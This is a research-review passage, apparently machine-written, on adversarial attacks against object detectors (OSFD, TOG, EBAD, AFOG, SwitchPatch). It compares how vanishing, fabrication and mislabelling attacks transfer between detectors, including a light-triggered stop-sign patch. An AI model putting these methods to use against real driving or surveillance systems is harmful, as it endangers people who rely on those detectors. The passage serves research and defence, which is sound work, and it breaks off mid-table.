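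Just outside the object, the original feature and the comparison value are both about 0. Rotating or enlarging the altered image moves part of the object's edge into this spot, where the feature might now be 1. Raising it to 2 increases the squared difference from 1 to 4, so the attack strengthens the feature. With $k = 1$, the altered image's features would start close to the comparison values, so the loss would not consistently favor weakening the object's own features.

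The formula doesn't refer to a box, a class label or an objectness score, so it doesn't specify how the detector should fail. The outcome depends on how each detector's later layers process the damaged features. Ding and colleagues found that large objects often broke up into several smaller boxes, while small objects tended to lose their own box and gain others nearby. On unseen detectors, the extra boxes didn't always appear, but the original object consistently went undetected in the examples they examined.

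That last observation qualifies the view that the attacker can't predict the failure. If the observation held in general, the attacker could at least expect objects to go missing, as the case for erasure suggests. But the evidence is again a set of pictures, and Ding and colleagues didn't count missing and extra boxes separately.

A feature loss can also have a definite goal, as in the guide-image phantom attack by Zhang and colleagues. They did not test the attack on unseen detectors, though, so we can't tell from their results whether such a goal transfers.

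### Features against outputs

Ding and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 Pascal VOC images, changing each pixel by at most 5 brightness levels out of 255. For each surrogate, the table gives the average mAP of seven unseen detectors, using COCO's stricter average over IoU thresholds. Without an attack, these averages are between 62 and 64. VFNet is a one-stage convolutional detector.

| Surrogate | TOG, random-output | Feature loss, $k = 1$ | OSFD loss, $k = 3$ | Full OSFD |
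|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 37.3 | 27.2 | 15.0 | 11.8 |
| VFNet | 21.5 | 13.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.0 | 14.7 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | 12.3 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

The first three attacks all use momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, and random resizing. Both are standard ways to improve transfer, so the differences between these attacks come mainly from the loss. OSFD's loss beats TOG's with every surrogate. With $k = 1$, however, the feature loss only moves features away from their original values, and it does slightly worse than TOG on Faster R-CNN and no better on Mask R-CNN. The full version of OSFD replaces the standard resizing with its own combination of rotation, resizing and blurring.

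These results are good evidence for attacking features instead of outputs. They provide little evidence about whether a goal hurts transfer, because the version of TOG in this comparison also has no goal and just maximizes the training loss.

### The 2026 benchmark

Winter and colleagues compared OSFD with attacks that have a goal, including EBAD, the context attack by Cai and colleagues, and Phantom Sponges. They tested COCO-trained detectors on the Pascal VOC 2007 test images and measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Phantom Sponges had only a weak effect.

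The table shows the percentage by which each attack lowered a detector's mAP. A dagger marks a result on a surrogate. EBAD and the context attack both ran at a setting of 30 and used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. EBAD also tuned its surrogate weights with feedback from YOLOv3, but it used no feedback from the other five detectors. Swin-T and Swin-L are small and large versions of the Swin backbone.

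| Detector | Backbone | Context attack | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 92.1† | 74.5† | 91.3† | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 95.7† | 72.5† | 90.7 | 95.7† | 89.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4† |
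| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

OSFD computed on YOLOv3 lowered mAP by at least 84% on every unseen detector except DINO. The two mislabeling attacks lowered YOLOX's score by only 11% to 12% and DINO's by less than 5%.

EBAD's effect fell from 74.5% on YOLOv3 to 12.1% on YOLOX, while OSFD's fell only from 91.3% to 84.3%. Part of this difference may arise because a mislabeling attack is supposed to keep the boxes in place, so it should do less overall damage. That can't explain all of it, because both attacks badly hurt their surrogates. These figures measure damage, so they don't show how often an object received the label the attacker had chosen.

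Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. For OSFD, their results support this only for DINO. DETR lost about 90% of its score, and Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, lost 85.5%. The mislabeling attacks damaged YOLOX, a convolutional detector, less than they damaged DETR or Mask R-CNN. Clean accuracy may be a better guide to robustness here than architecture, because the three detectors with the highest clean scores also lost the least to mislabeling.

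Damage also seems to transfer better when the surrogate and target have similar backbones. OSFD lowered DINO's score by 40.2% when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN, which also has a Swin backbone, compared with 15.4% when it was Faster R-CNN. However, OSFD lowered the score by 27.3% with YOLOv3 as the surrogate, which does not share a backbone with DINO.

The benchmark's separate scores for locating and naming objects contain a duplicated row, so the mAP figures above are the ones to use for FCOS and Mask R-CNN.

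A more serious limit is that the benchmark has no vanishing attack, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with public code that fit their rules. They also left out visible patches, which account for most of the research on hiding people. OSFD beat two mislabeling attacks and one fabrication attack, but the benchmark can't show whether it would have beaten a vanishing attack.

### What retraining suggests

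The benchmark's test of a defense also offers some indirect evidence. Winter and colleagues retrained detectors on images altered by one attack and tested them against the other attacks. If a random-output attack and a mislabeling attack damage the same features, training against one should help against the other.

It did, but not equally. The table shows mAP for Faster R-CNN, which OSFD used as its surrogate. The two mislabeling attacks were again tested with a budget of 30, but the EBAD training images came from a stronger version with a budget of 50.

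| Retrained on | No attack | Context attack | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 80.4 | 8.0 | 31.8 | 3.6 |
| OSFD images | 74.5 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 67.4 |
| Strong EBAD images | 74.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 33.7 |

Training against OSFD gave good protection from both mislabeling attacks, while training against EBAD gave only partial protection from OSFD. This fits the idea that OSFD damages the features mislabeling depends on, along with others. It also fits Winter and colleagues' simpler explanation that training against a weaker attack doesn't prepare a detector for a stronger one.

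### Counting the objects

Two detectors can both have a low mAP yet fail in different ways. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) examined this by counting the objects of each class that two models reported for the same altered images.

They attacked Faster R-CNN on 1,000 driving scenes from the BDD100K dataset, with a budget of 16 brightness levels and 40 steps. The attack maximized the detector's combined error in classifying and locating objects. The other model, Mask R-CNN, performs instance segmentation, outlining each object as well as naming it. Both models had a ResNet-50 backbone.

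The attack lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 30.2 to 0.18 and Mask R-CNN's from 19.8 to 1.5, so the damage transferred very well. But the same perturbation made Faster R-CNN report many more false objects than Mask R-CNN, especially in the "rider" and "motorcycle" classes, even though the two models had the same backbone design and very similar detection methods. The sizes of the false objects also differed between the models.

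This shows that the form of the damage can change when the amount hardly does, but the attack had no specific goal that could have been lost. The published comparison is a chart of counts, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often individual objects disappeared or changed labels.

Their results also clarify the role of the backbone. The table shows how the attack on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 affected several models. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, and PVT is a transformer.

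| Model | Backbone | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| RetinaNet | PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 |

Changing the detector made little difference when the backbone stayed the same, but switching to a Swin backbone preserved more than half of the score even with the same detector. In the older TOG results, however, images made on Faster R-CNN barely affected SSD, although both used a VGG16 backbone. TOG's smaller budget of 8 levels and its limit of ten steps may partly explain this.

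Chen and colleagues used disagreement between models to detect attacks. They matched detections that overlapped enough and had the same label, then calculated what share of each model's detections had a match. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. When the models were similar, an attack on one could lower the score to almost 0, and in the best cases the method separated clean and attacked images almost perfectly.

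A low score can occur even when two models fail in the same way. If each reported hundreds of phantom objects in different places, they would disagree on nearly every box, although both had suffered a fabrication attack. The object counts are better evidence of whether the failures differ.

An attacker who has access to both models can also make their errors more alike. For one pair, the consistency score was 0.91 on clean images and 0.10 after an attack on the detector alone. Attacking both models raised it to 0.34, and adding a term that rewards agreement raised it to 0.52. The average precision of both models stayed below 3. An attacker can therefore partly control the form of the damage, at least on models the attacker has access to.

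### AFOG and the effect of resizing

The results for AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), the attack that Yahn and colleagues built for transformer detectors, suggest that a goal does not always make an attack weaker. If it did, the difference should already appear on a detector that the attacker has.

AFOG learns both a perturbation and a map of where to apply it:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}(x + A \odot P)$$

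$P$ is the perturbation, $A$ is a map with a weight for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The projection $\Pi$ works as in TOG. The map starts at 1 everywhere, and each step adjusts both $P$ and $A$ to increase the detector's errors in boxes and labels. Over time, the attack concentrates on the pixels where changes do the most harm, which can include background areas such as the sky above a boat. Learning the map improved the attack by an average of 15.1%.

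The basic version of AFOG is a random-output attack. Yahn and colleagues tested it on twelve detectors with full access. The vanishing version did more damage than the basic one on eleven of them, and the fabrication version did more on seven. On AlignDETR, for example, the basic attack left an mAP of 18.1, compared with 1.6 for vanishing and 1.4 for fabrication. So a goal doesn't generally weaken an attack when the attacker has full access to the detector. Any advantage of having no goal would have to appear when the attack is transferred to another detector.

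The main AFOG tests can't settle that question because they cover only detectors whose gradients the attack used. Winter and colleagues considered adding AFOG to their benchmark but found that it often failed even on the original detector after the image was resized. With a budget of 30 brightness levels, it reduced DETR's mAP from 80.3 to 13.23 at the image size used for the attack. When they resized the altered images to their original dimensions, mAP rose back to 66.56.

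Resizing doesn't ruin every attack to this extent. Chow and colleagues computed TOG's random-output attack on YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels, then reduced the altered images to 352 by 352. The mAP was 25.26, compared with 82.71 for clean images at that size. They resized by copying the nearest pixel because this preserved the pattern better. Random resizing during optimization, as in OSFD, should also make an attack less dependent on one size.

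### Whether the missing goal explains OSFD's success

OSFD may transfer well because it is better designed, not because it has no goal. It is newer than the two mislabeling attacks in the benchmark, and it might also transfer better because it runs longer or changes the image more visibly.

Visibility is the easiest of these to check. Winter and colleagues measured it with LPIPS, which compares how a neural network represents two images and matches human judgments better than a simple count of pixel changes. In their experience, people can hardly see changes that score below 0.2, while changes above 0.3 leave visible marks. The last column shows how much each attack lowered YOLOX's mAP.

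| Attack | Year | Time per image | LPIPS | Fall in mAP on YOLOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context attack, setting 10 | 2022 | 84 s | 0.13 | 3.8% |
| Context attack, setting 30 | 2022 | 84 s | 0.31 | 10.6% |
| EBAD, budget 30 | 2023 | 17 s | 0.40 | 12.1% |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 2024 | 44 s | 0.20 | 84.3% |
| OSFD from Faster R-CNN | 2024 | 44 s | 0.17 | 70.2% |

OSFD is more visible than the weaker version of the context attack, but less visible than the stronger version and much less visible than EBAD at a budget of 30. Visibility therefore can't explain its lead over those two. Computing time can't explain it either, because OSFD is slower than EBAD but takes only about half as long as the context attack.

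Better technique is a much stronger candidate explanation. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, Ding and colleagues removed the rotation, resizing and blurring from OSFD, and the average mAP of the unseen detectors rose from 3.9 to 19.5. That made the attack weaker than TOG with standard random resizing, which brought the average to 13.0. Removing only one of the three transformations raised OSFD's average to between 4.6 and 6.2, so the combination mattered more than any one of them.

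Tests of TOG also show that lacking a goal isn't enough to make an attack transfer. In the original 2020 test, the random-output attack from Faster R-CNN had no goal, yet it had almost no effect on YOLOv3 or SSD. Four years later, Ding and colleagues ran it with momentum, random resizing and 200 steps instead of ten, and it lowered the average on unseen detectors from about 62 to 13, though the detectors and images had changed too.

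Phantom Sponges, the benchmark's only fabrication attack, doesn't compute a new perturbation for each image. Winter and colleagues expected it to be weaker for that reason, so its poor results are little evidence against fabrication as a goal.

A fair test would give vanishing, fabrication and mislabeling attacks the same image changes, number of steps and visibility as OSFD, then count each kind of failure on every unseen detector. None of these studies ran such a test. A vanishing attack would be the most useful addition, because Ding and colleagues' pictures suggest that missing objects are the most consistent result of OSFD.

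## Whether the ranking depends on how success is counted

Researchers who seem to disagree about which attack goal transfers best are often measuring different things. A vanishing rate is usually a share of objects, while a fabrication rate may be a share of images. The choice of measure can change how the goals rank even when the detector's output stays the same.

### Three success rates

In the July 2020 TOG paper, Chow and colleagues define a separate success rate for each goal. All three compare the boxes a detector returns on the clean image, $\hat{O}(x)$, with those it returns on the altered image, $\hat{O}(x')$. The vanishing rate is the share of the original boxes that no new box covers:

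$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{van}} = \frac{\sum_{x} \sum_{o \in \hat{O}(x)} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{no } o' \in \hat{O}(x') \text{ has } \mathrm{IoU}(o, o') \ge t\right]}{\sum_{x} |\hat{O}(x)|}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is the overlap at which two boxes count as the same object. Labels don't matter here, so a person relabeled as a dog hasn't vanished. If a person's box shrinks so much that the overlap falls below $t$, the person counts as vanished even if the detector still reports a person there.

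The fabrication rate is the share of images in the test set $D$ on which the detector returns more boxes than before:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{fab}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\, |\hat{O}(x')| > |\hat{O}(x)| \,\right]$$

One extra box of any class, anywhere in the image, is enough.

The mislabeling rate is again a share of objects, but it has two conditions. A new box must cover the old one, and it must have the label $T(o)$ that the attacker chose for that object:

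$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{mis}} = \frac{\sum_{x} \sum_{o \in \hat{O}(x)} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{some } o' \in \hat{O}(x') \text{ has } \mathrm{IoU}(o, o') \ge t \text{ and label } T(o)\right]}{\sum_{x} |\hat{O}(x)|}$$

Fabrication therefore has the least strict success criterion and mislabeling the strictest. Other papers use different criteria. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoor attacks, counts an image as a mislabeling success if at least one object in it gets the chosen label, but as a "global disappearance" only if the detector misses every object.

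To see how much the counting method matters, suppose each test image has five objects. After an attack, the detector misses one, gives another the label the attacker chose, and reports two objects of that class that aren't there.

| Failure | Rate by the 2020 formulas | Rate by *DETOUR*'s rules |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | 20% | 0% |
| Mislabeling | 20% | 100% |
| Fabrication | 100% | 100% |

With one phantom per image instead of two, the number of boxes stays at five, and the 2020 fabrication rate drops from 100% to 0%.

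Even papers on the same attack goal count success differently. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* cites one vanishing study that counts an attack as successful only if it suppresses every box in the image, and another that reports separate rates for images and for individual objects. Winter and colleagues conclude that success rates from different papers can't be compared directly.

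### The TOG variants on a second YOLOv3

One published table compares all the TOG goals on the same pair of detectors with the same measure. Winter and colleagues made TOG images on one implementation of YOLOv3 and ran them on another, from the MMDetection library. The table gives their mAP scores and the losses calculated from them. The last column divides the loss on the target by the loss on the source.

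| Attack | Source mAP | Target mAP | Points lost on source | Points lost on target | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 | – | – | – |
| Random-output | 1.88 | 59.47 | 76.84 | 16.37 | 21% |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 | 61.50 | 8.97 | 15% |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 | 41.63 | 7.69 | 18% |
| Mislabeling, least-likely | 16.44 | 69.68 | 62.28 | 6.16 | 10% |
| Mislabeling, most-likely | 20.53 | 70.24 | 58.19 | 5.60 | 10% |

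Vanishing attacks rank above fabrication attacks when success is counted as points lost on the target detector, but below them when it is counted as the share of the damage that carries over. An attacker cares about the points lost, while a researcher who wants to know whether an effect transfers to another detector needs the share.

Fabrication's lead in the last column depends on its poor result on the source, and that result is suspicious. In the original tests by Chow and colleagues, both attacks left YOLOv3 with an mAP below 1. If both had done equal damage to the source here too, vanishing would lead in both points lost and the share carried over. Winter and colleagues don't explain why the attacks were so much weaker in their test. Resizing the images may be part of the reason, since it badly weakened AFOG in the same study.

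Vanishing and fabrication differ by only 1.28 points on the target, and that result comes from one pair of detectors. Random noise was not tested, so some of each loss may be unrelated to the attacker's goal. This is too little evidence to rank either attack above the other.

The top and bottom of the table are more stable, with random-output first and mislabeling last by both calculations. Mislabeling may be last partly because forcing a chosen label depends on how each detector separates its classes. The random-output attack has an advantage in this test because it maximizes every kind of error at once and mAP penalizes them all.

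### What mAP leaves out

If the vanishing images made the second YOLOv3 report phantoms instead of missing objects, the 8.97 points would still appear in the vanishing row.

mAP also puts an odd price on false boxes. Suppose a detector finds all ten real objects of a class, for an average precision of 100. Erasing five of them lowers the score to about 50. Adding ten phantoms that outrank all the real objects also lowers it to 50, under the common method that credits each recall level with the best precision at that level or beyond. Phantoms that rank below the real objects cost nothing, so they can transfer without affecting mAP, although a system with a low confidence threshold would act on them.

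A vanishing attack can also succeed without lowering mAP. Evaluators usually keep boxes with very low scores when they compute mAP, and the scores affect the result only through how they rank the boxes. If an attack halved every confidence score, the ranking and the mAP would stay the same, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would find nothing.

Counting false boxes and missed objects separately only partly distinguishes the attacks. In their April paper, Chow and colleagues associate vanishing with lower recall and mislabeling with lower precision. But a person mislabeled as a dog counts as both a false dog and a missed person, so mislabeling lowers recall as well. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* likewise treats a rise in either error rate as a possible sign of mislabeling.

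### Separate scores for finding and naming

Winter and colleagues address this with two extra scores. The first, APloc, is average precision with all the classes merged into one, so a box is correct if it is in the right place, whatever its label. The second, the classification success ratio (CSR), covers naming:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{\text{real objects found and given the right label}}{\text{all real objects}}$$

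To compute CSR, the evaluator takes the most confident box that overlaps each real object enough and checks the box's label. The formula divides by all real objects, so a missed object lowers CSR just as a wrong label does, although Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of failures to find objects. The two scores are most useful together, because each type of failure, when it occurs alone, produces a different pattern of scores.

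| Failure | APloc (finding) | CSR (naming) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Falls | Falls |
| Fabrication | Falls if the phantoms rank high | Unchanged |
| Mislabeling | Roughly unchanged | Falls |

On YOLOv3, EBAD, the mislabeling attack that balances its surrogates, lowered APloc by 19.5% and CSR by 51.0%. The detector still found most objects but gave many of them the wrong label. mAP fell by 74.5%, but it could have fallen by a similar amount if the objects had disappeared.

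The next table shows whether these patterns hold on other detectors. Each cell gives the percentage fall in APloc, then in CSR. YOLOv3 was a surrogate for all three attacks, and the other detectors were unseen.

| Detector | EBAD | Context attack | OSFD from YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 19.5 / 51.0 | 52.1 / 67.8 | 93.5 / 70.2 |
| DETR | 20.1 / 34.3 | 35.2 / 28.7 | 93.9 / 66.7 |
| YOLOX | 8.4 / 10.7 | 7.7 / 7.5 | 89.3 / 63.4 |
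| DINO | 3.6 / 2.8 | 2.8 / 2.3 | 29.9 / 12.4 |

EBAD's pattern is weaker on DETR and almost gone on YOLOX. The context attack also aims to change labels, but it hurt DETR's ability to find objects more than its ability to label them. Winter and colleagues note that the attack's helper phantoms may explain some of this. Still, the shift between YOLOv3 and DETR suggests that part of a mislabeling attack's effect on an unseen detector is damage other than mislabeling.

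After OSFD, the feature attack with no particular goal, DETR still found and correctly named about 31% of real objects, but its APloc was only about 5. If Winter and colleagues computed both scores from the same boxes, many wrong boxes must have ranked above the correct ones. By the point in the ranking where DETR had found 31% of the objects, more than four in five of its boxes must have been wrong. In that case, OSFD's images made an unseen detector report many false or badly placed boxes as well as miss objects.

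Neither APloc nor CSR counts how often the attacker's chosen label appeared. They also can't distinguish vanishing from a mixture of fabricated objects and wrong labels, because both outcomes lower both scores.

### Thresholds, budgets and patches

Changing the confidence threshold alone can reverse a ranking, because a high threshold favors vanishing attacks and a low one favors fabrication attacks. Published tests use thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8. Counting boxes over a range of thresholds avoids this problem, but Chow and colleagues did so only on the detectors they had used to compute the attacks.

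Success rates also depend on which objects are attacked. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) found that objects the detector was less confident about were easier to attack, for every detector and every attack in the experiment. A test set full of small, blurry objects will therefore raise success rates. In the same experiment, vanishing attacks succeeded more often than mislabeling attacks on all five detectors. The odds of success were 61% lower for mislabeling than for vanishing on YOLOv3 and 42% lower on SSD. These results are for the detectors that were attacked, so they don't show whether either attack transfers.

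When each goal has its own attack, differences in perturbation also make the goals harder to compare. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, OSFD changed pixels less than EBAD did at a budget of 10, yet its score on LPIPS, a measure of visible change, was nearly twice as high. The TOG variants are better matched, with images on YOLOv3 scoring between 0.873 and 0.879 on SSIM, a similarity measure where 1 means identical.

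A patch that repaints a tenth of a person's body can't be measured on the same scale as an attack that changes every pixel slightly. Winter and colleagues left patches out of their benchmark for this reason. But most of the evidence for vanishing attacks comes from patches, while most of the evidence for targeted mislabeling comes from faint changes to the whole image, so comparing the two bodies of work also means comparing two kinds of attack.

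### One patch with two goals

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a fair comparison because it uses the same patch for hiding and mislabeling. The patch goes on a stop sign and is meant to do nothing in ordinary light. Under one color of light, it should hide the sign from the detector, and under another, it should make the detector report a traffic light.

The team made a patch using each of three detectors and tested it on the other two. The simulation used KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a moving car. The physical test used a printed patch and a colored flashlight. The table gives success rates in percent.

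| Surrogate | Target | Mislabeling, simulated | Hiding, simulated | Mislabeling, physical | Hiding, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 49.9 | 57.5 | 59.8 | 81.2 |
| YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | 41.0 | 82.5 | 64.3 | 90.6 |
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 94.7 |
| YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | 52.7 | 83.9 | 61.9 | 86.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 32.3 | 36.7 | 82.6 | 83.2 |

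Hiding does better in all six simulated comparisons and five of the six physical ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of patterns that can hide a sign. But in simulation, the lead is large only when Faster R-CNN is the target, and is between 4 and 8 points in the other four comparisons.

The ranking changes again when each attack's success rate on the target model is divided by its success rate on the surrogate. Hiding keeps the larger share of its original success in five of the six pairs in simulation, but mislabeling keeps the larger share in the physical tests. For example, the YOLOv3 patch hid the sign from YOLOv3 itself 98.9% of the time and from YOLOv5 81.2% of the time, so hiding kept 82% of its success. Mislabeling fell only from 60.2% to 59.8%, so it kept 99%. Hiding had more room to fall because its success rate on YOLOv3 was close to 100%, and an attacker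 would still choose it because it succeeded more often on both models.

For the patch made on Faster R-CNN and simulated on YOLOv5, both goals reportedly succeed 37.5% of the time. That is higher than the success rate for either goal, which is impossible if all three rates describe the same images. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which color triggers which goal.

Differences between the goals may be partly due to the colors of the lights. On YOLOv3, both goals succeeded together in 37.2% of simulated cases when the blue light was dimmed to a quarter of its strength, but in only 11.0% when the green light was dimmed by the same amount. The goals also interfere with each other because they share a patch. When Jiang and colleagues added more goals, combined success fell to 4.7% with seven and to zero with eight.

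The study supports ranking hiding above one particular mislabeling, of a stop sign as a traffic light. It doesn't show where fabrication ranks, because none of the detector tests attempted fabrication.

### A large test of one goal

Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger transfer experiment in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, but it does not compare attack goals. They trained 42 detectors to find ships, using six YOLO models and seven combinations of three maritime datasets. They then attacked each detector with images made on all 42, including itself, for 1,764 attacks at a budget of 8 levels out of 255.

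All 1,764 attacks used TOG fabrication. The researchers merged every kind of vessel into a single class, "maritime object", so no attack could have caused a mislabeling. They measured success by the percentage fall in mAP, which doesn't distinguish phantom ships from missed ones. They used the April 2020 version of TOG fabrication, which is nearly a random-output attack, so the word "fabrication" in the results should be read with caution.

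Manasut and colleagues found that surrogates trained on all three datasets produced images that transferred better than those from surrogates trained on one. They attribute this to overlap with the targets' training data. When they removed every surrogate-target pair that shared data, surrogates trained on two datasets did no better than those trained on one. Many transfer tests use surrogates and targets trained on the same COCO images, which may make every attack goal look more transferable than it would be against a company's private detector.

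### An experiment that could settle the order

A decisive test would give every goal the same unit of success. In each image, the attacker would get one location and one try:

1. For vanishing, make the detector miss one selected object.
2. For mislabeling, make it give that same object a chosen label, with similar and dissimilar labels tested separately.
3. For fabrication, make it report an object of a chosen class and size in a selected empty spot.

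All the attacks would use the same surrogate, optimization settings and visibility limit, with visibility measured on the finished image. The controls would be random noise of equal visibility and a random-output attack. The targets would include detectors with different backbones and training data, and some without NMS.

Whichever failure an attack was meant to cause, the researchers would then record whether the detector labeled each object correctly, gave it the chosen label, gave it another wrong label or missed it. They would also count the phantom objects in each image. They would repeat these counts at several confidence thresholds and report both the attack's success rate on the target and the share of its success on the surrogate that carried over.

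Such records would also test the claim that attacks transfer damage but not the attacker's goal. If vanishing, mislabeling and fabrication images all caused the same mix of failures on an unseen detector, the goal would not have transferred. If each attack mainly caused its intended failure, and did so more often than noise, the goal would have transferred. If vanishing succeeded more often at a threshold of 0.5 and fabrication at 0.25, their ranking would depend on the target's settings.

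## Why a chosen label rarely survives the move to another detector

When an attacker changes only one object's label and gets a single try, the new label seldom appears on an unseen detector. In the first context study by Cai and colleagues, it appeared in about 18% of attempts on Pascal VOC and 10.5% on COCO, at a budget of 10. Possible reasons are that the attack must meet several conditions at once, that models may disagree about which changes lead to a given class, that detectors score their boxes differently, and that relabeling may be hard even on a detector the attacker has. Measurements support some of these explanations, but others are still guesses.

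### One label among many

An object has 19 possible wrong labels in Pascal VOC and 79 in COCO. If an attack made an unseen detector give every object a wrong label, picked uniformly at random, the attacker's chosen label would appear 5.3% of the time on VOC and 1.3% on COCO. If only half the objects got a wrong label, the rates would fall to 2.6% and 0.6%.

The measured rates are about three times the VOC figure and eight times the COCO figure, so some of the attacker's choice carries over. How much is uncertain because Bao and colleagues found that labels close in meaning to the objects in a scene transfer more easily than others. A better baseline would be how often a random-output attack of the same strength produces the chosen label.

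The success rate for a clean relabeling is also the product of three other rates:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{box stays}) \times P(\text{old label loses} \mid \text{box stays}) \times P(\text{chosen label wins} \mid \text{box stays, old label loses})$$

With invented rates of 90%, 60% and 40%, the attack succeeds only 22% of the time, although none of the three steps is hopeless.

For an attacker with full access to the detector, imposing the chosen label is the step most likely to fail. When Chow and colleagues targeted the least-likely class, the box stayed and the old label disappeared almost every time, but roughly a fifth or more of the objects got a wrong label other than the target. When they targeted the most-likely class, this happened to only a small share of objects.

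On an unseen detector, the attack can fail to change an object's label at all, let alone to the chosen one. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, EBAD barely affected YOLOX, and most objects kept both their box and their original label.

### Leaving one class and entering another

Image classifiers give one label to a whole picture, so they let us study labels without boxes. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five classifiers on 100 photographs that all five labeled correctly. The models choose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, so an attack that only made them pick labels at random would still produce the attacker's chosen label about 0.1% of the time.

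For each photograph, the researchers picked a target label far in meaning from the true one. They computed the attack on one model and tried it on the other four, then computed it on four models together and tried it on the fifth. They also ran attacks meant to cause any wrong label. The table gives success rates on models that were not used to compute the attack.

| Unseen model | Any wrong label, one surrogate | Chosen label, one surrogate | Any wrong label, four surrogates | Chosen label, four surrogates |
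|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 1–4% | 100% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 1–2% | 99% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 0–3% | 98% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 1–2% | 94% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 1% | 95% | 11% |

With one surrogate, the unseen models gave a wrong label about 80% of the time on average, but the chosen label only 1.6% of the time. With four surrogates, the chosen label transferred much more often, especially when the unseen model and two of the surrogates were ResNets. Attacks with a chosen label also had to change the images more, moving pixels by about 30 brightness levels (root mean square), compared with about 17 for the four-surrogate attack that accepted any wrong label.

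Liu and colleagues then looked at the geometry. They found that the gradients of different models are nearly at right angles to each other. For a small change $\delta$ to an image, the unseen model's loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos \varphi$$

where $g$ is the unseen model's gradient and $\varphi$ is the angle between $g$ and $\delta$. If the attacker moves along the surrogate's gradient and $\varphi$ is close to 90 degrees, the unseen model's loss barely changes. On its own, this would predict that neither kind of attack transfers, so it can't explain why one does and the other doesn't.

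The boundaries between classes offer a better explanation. The researchers changed a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, then recorded the label that each of five models gave at every point on the resulting plane of images. The correct label held only in a central area, whose outline was similar on all five models. A change that moves the image out of this area on one model therefore tends to do the same on the others.

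Outside the area, the models agreed less. The first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" on all three ResNets, but farther out even the ResNets gave different labels. Each model's slice also contained only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attacker searching it for a particular label would usually not find it.

Another slice followed the direction of a targeted attack computed on four surrogate models, with ResNet-101 left out. The areas where the surrogates gave the target label lined up well. ResNet-101's area had nearly the same center but was much smaller, so an image could be well inside the target area on all four surrogates and still fall outside it on ResNet-101. These slices all use one photograph, so they illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it.

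*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes the problem in terms of probability. An attack produces images that are close to the original and that the surrogate associates with the target class, but another classifier may assign those images a low probability. The paper illustrates this with a diagram but does not measure it.

### How far classifier attacks have come

The small target area is not a fixed barrier, because better attack methods have helped greatly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. Its tests with chosen labels used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a ResNet-50 surrogate, 300 steps and a limit of 16 brightness levels out of 255. The table shows how often four of the attacks produced the chosen label on the surrogate and on seven unseen models,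 three convolutional and four transformer-based.

| Attack | Surrogate | Worst unseen model | Best unseen model | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 0.9% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
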